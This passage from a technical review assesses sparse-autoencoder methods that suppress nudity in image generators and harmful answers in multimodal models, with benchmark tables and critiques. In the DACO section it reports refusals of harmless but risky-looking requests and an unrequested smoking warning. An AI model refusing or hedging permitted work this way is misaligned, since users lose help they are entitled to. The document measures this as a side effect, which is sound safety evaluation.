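*D-Scope* makes neither of the obvious comparisons, with NudeNet or with a linear classifier trained on the same activations and the same 77 images. None of the other image studies in this section compares SAE features with an ordinary filter at a matched false-positive rate. These studies report experiments, not filters in use on a public service.

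The evidence from language models is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained on SAE features did better at safety-related tasks than classifiers trained on the model's hidden states or on word counts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features rarely beat the original activations, except in conditions such as scarce data or noisy labels. In *AxBench*, too, a linear probe was slightly better at detection than the best SAE feature.

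SAEs may be more useful when nobody has labelled examples of unsafe content. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses detectors that flag text that is unusual compared with safe text. Moving one detector from the original activations to SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. The approach could suit image categories for which collecting examples is illegal or harmful, but the experiment covered only text.

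*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses an ordinary classifier, a linear probe on the original activations, to control edits to an image generator's SAE features. It strengthens an edit until the probe no longer detects the concept in most patches, because the probe can also detect traces that the selected features miss.

A fair comparison would need a fixed test set and threshold, since published scores for ordinary filters vary widely. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured an F1 of 76.7% for Google's filter ShieldGemma-2 on 1,054 images from the sexual-content part of the UnsafeBench benchmark, whereas ShieldGemma-2's developers had reported 64.2%. Differences in threshold, prompt and choice of test images may explain the gap.

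### Concept Steerers

The best-known use of SAEs against unsafe images is not a filter, since it changes the prompt's encoding instead of blocking the prompt. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained a TopK SAE on the tenth layer of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It has 3,072 features, 32 of which are active on each token. To suppress nudity, the method

1. encodes a short list of words for the concept, such as "naked" and "nude", with the text encoder and then the SAE;
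2. multiplies the resulting coefficients by a negative strength λ, such as −0.5;
3. decodes them and adds the result to the encoding of the user's prompt.

As a formula, with *x* for the prompt's encoding and *z* for the concept's coefficients,

x′ = x + λ(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ)

The user's prompt never goes through the SAE, so the edit doesn't discard any of it as reconstruction error. But the edit is the same for every prompt. If the concept has a coefficient of 4 on a nudity feature, the method subtracts 2 units of that feature's atom both from a prompt that contains 5 units and from a prompt about a tree, which contains none. The projection that Shivam and colleagues use to erase identities avoids this by subtracting only what is present.

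Kim and Ghadiyaram tested the method on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. They also used four sets of prompts designed to get around safety measures, with λ at −0.7 instead of −0.5. The shares of images in which NudeNet found nudity were:

| Method | I2P | Average over the four harder sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 87.1% |
| ESD | 2.87% | 16.5% |
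| MACE | 1.51% | 1.7% |
| UCE | 0.87% | 17.1% |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.8% |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% |

Kim and Ghadiyaram's 0.36% on I2P is 17 images and TraSCE's 0.45% is 21, so their lead is four images. They also trained the SAE on the I2P prompts and used I2P results to compare layers, dictionary sizes and strengths, which favours their method there. The harder sets are a better test because the SAE never saw them in training. They describe their method as the most robust on average, but MACE, which changes the model's weights, did better.

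The negative prompt is the most informative baseline because it uses no SAE, only classifier-free guidance to steer away from a written description. It did nearly as well as the SAE method on I2P but much worse on the harder sets. A more direct control would subtract the concept's original encoding instead of its SAE reconstruction. The main comparison omits this control, so it isn't clear how much the sparse features contribute.

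The edit did little harm to ordinary images. On captions from COCO, the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 31.3 to 30.8. When 22 people compared safe images with and without the edit, they chose the edited image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. The edit increased generation time from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds per image, compared with 15.62 seconds for TraSCE. The same dictionary also reduced violent content, although one competing method reduced it slightly more while degrading image quality much more. This supports reusing one dictionary for several categories.

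### Nudity results for SAEs inside the denoising network

SAeUron and SAEmnesia edit the denoising network instead of the text encoding. Cassano and colleagues tested both on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with their method of replacing patches. They counted every exposed body part that NudeNet detected, including armpits, bellies and feet. These three made up 381 of the 743 detections for the unmodified model, so the table also gives the total without them:

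| Method | All detections | Breasts, buttocks and genitals only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 743 | 362 |
| UCE | 182 | 62 |
| ESD (better of two versions) | 123 | 42 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 |
| SAeUron with patch replacement | 21 | 9 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 47 | 18 |
| SAEmnesia with patch replacement, one feature | 27 | 7 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 9 | 5 |
| SAEmnesia with patch replacement, two features | 7 | 3 |

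The SAE methods left far fewer detections than UCE or ESD, but so did other methods. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 15 detections for its own method, which retrains the generator with a safety reward, and 18 to 23 for other recent ones.

These counts can't be compared with the percentages for Concept Steerers, because the two studies must have applied NudeNet differently. For the unmodified model, 17.8% of 4,703 prompts is about 837 images with nudity. The other study counted only 743 body parts, although every flagged image must contain at least one. Kim and Ghadiyaram accepted any detection with a confidence of at least 0.45. With a threshold of 0.6, *SafeDiffusion-R1* counted 646 body parts for the same model.

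NudeNet also produces many false positives. *TEA* (2026) ran NudeNet and LlavaGuard on the same images, generated by the unmodified FLUX.1-dev from one of the harder prompt sets. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them and LlavaGuard 11.5%. Part of the gap arises because LlavaGuard doesn't treat bare skin on a clothed person as unsafe in itself. *VisualErase* (2026) therefore counts an image as explicit only if LlavaGuard's answers also support that label. So few detections remain that a handful of false positives could reverse the order of the best methods in the table.

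A low count of flagged images can also mean that the method ruined the images, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns. This applies to SAEmnesia's one-feature edit, which spoiled nearly every image. With patch replacement, 39.7% of the images still had artifacts, which is too high for a product. A filter that blocked the same images would at least not show the user a damaged one.

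### Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control

Multimodal language models need protection against harmful requests that combine text and images. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, published in April, edit the model's activations so that it gives a safer answer. Their method, DACO, first builds a dictionary of named concepts:

1. Take about 15,000 concept names from WordNet.
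2. For each name, find photographs with captions in which both the picture and the caption match it, according to CLIP.
3. Run the multimodal model on these pairs and on pairs that match the name poorly. The difference between the average activations is the concept's direction.
4. Have a stronger model rate each concept as desirable or undesirable.

The matching step ranks pairs by the product of the two similarities, not their average. A pair with similarities of 0.9 for the picture and 0.1 for the caption has the same average as one with 0.5 for both, but it ranks lower because its product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

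DACO then uses the concept directions as the starting atoms of an SAE and trains it on the model's activations. After training, it labels an atom as undesirable if it lies close to the average direction of the most undesirable concepts, and labels desirable atoms in the same way. While the model answers, DACO removes the contribution of every undesirable atom and adds a fixed amount of every desirable one. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error.

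The table gives average safety scores on JailBreakV, a benchmark of harmful requests. Another model rated each answer as safe (1), controversial (0.5) or unsafe (0). MMMU is a test of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL: safety | MMMU | LLaVA 1.6: safety | MMMU | InternVL3.5: safety | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 54.6% | 0.20 | 34.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |
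| Safety instructions in the prompt | 0.62 | 51.6% | 0.31 | 32.8% | 0.76 | 62.9% |
| Concept dictionary without an SAE | 0.75 | 49.6% | 0.69 | 32.6% | 0.93 | 59.5% |
| DACO | 0.84 | 52.1% | 0.80 | 33.1% | 0.97 | 62.0% |

DACO was the safest method on all three models and lowered MMMU scores by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points. The SAE did better than the dictionary alone on both safety and MMMU. On Qwen2.5-VL, an SAE with ordinary initialization scored 0.82 on safety and 50.5% on MMMU. Initializing from the named concepts therefore added little to safety but accounted for most of the gain on MMMU.

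DACO raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that look risky from 9% to 11%, while safety instructions raised it to 22%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to reporting a false-positive rate, but it misses milder side effects. For example, when given a picture with visible cigarettes and asked for an advertisement for a family beach, the edited model wrote one but began with a warning about smoking. DACO also made each token about 15% slower to generate.

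The comparison includes prompting and steering but not an ordinary filter. Qwen3Guard, the model that rated the answers, is a safety classifier and could serve as one. Replacing every answer it didn't rate safe with a standard refusal would give a nearly perfect safety score, since Qwen3Guard also does the rating, and wouldn't lower the MMMU score unless it blocked harmless answers. DACO needs no second model and can still give a helpful answer where the filter would only refuse, but these real advantages concern convenience more than safety.

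Users can only partly inspect why DACO makes an edit. For one harmful request, the nine most active atoms lay closest to concepts that included "criminal record" and "aggressiveness", but also "franchise" and "capitalization". The edit uses only the two group labels, not these names. Safety improved as Luo and colleagues raised the maximum cosine distance for joining a group from 0.05 to 0.11. If this distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, as usual, any two atoms in a group have a similarity of at least 0.58 at the 0.11 limit. DACO would then be editing along two groups of similar directions rather than adjusting thousands of concepts separately.

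### Measuring control as well as detection

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, published in October, argue that correct classification says too little about a model's safety. They propose also reporting whether

- a probe can detect the unsafe content from the model's activations;
- the signal depends on the combination of image and text;
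- editing the signal changes it as intended;
- the same edit leaves harmless inputs alone.

Their test case is implicit toxicity, which can arise from an image and a text that seem harmless separately. They trained SAEs on LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5-9B, a general multimodal model.

High probe accuracy was misleading in both models. A probe on Qwen3.5's activations was 88% accurate, but it gave implicit toxicity an average probability of 0.81 with the image and 0.82 without it, so it relied mostly on the text. On LlavaGuard, a similar probe was 91% accurate on a random split of the data but 33% accurate on groups of examples it had not trained on, the same as guessing among three classes. Subtracting the activations for the image alone and the text alone before training raised accuracy on the unseen groups to 98%.

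Park and colleagues measured the effect of the edits using the output of a small classifier that takes the SAE features as input. In LlavaGuard, setting one well-chosen feature to zero removed the implicit-toxicity signal, and the classifier then labelled every harmless input correctly. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero also removed the signal, but the classifier then labelled every harmless input toxic. In Qwen3.5, they found no feature or direction that removed the signal without also causing harmless inputs to be mislabelled.

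The SAE wasn't necessary for the success in LlavaGuard, since removing the difference between the average toxic and average harmless activation worked equally well on every measure. The results also changed erratically with the number of features set to zero. The classifier labelled every harmless input correctly with eight features zeroed, but labelled them all explicitly toxic with 16 and implicitly toxic with 32. The classifier is probably responding to out-of-distribution codes, so its output is a poor guide to what the model would do.

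The effect on LlavaGuard's answers was much smaller. On 200 requests where a harmless image and a harmless text lead to an unsafe answer, the edit reduced unsafe answers from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judge and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. It caused no failures on 200 safe requests. Park and colleagues are right that detecting a signal doesn't establish control over it, and in their own results, controlling an internal signal barely changed what the model wrote. A filter doesn't need such control, since it only has to classify correctly. For methods that edit the model, such as DACO, tests on finished answers should matter most.
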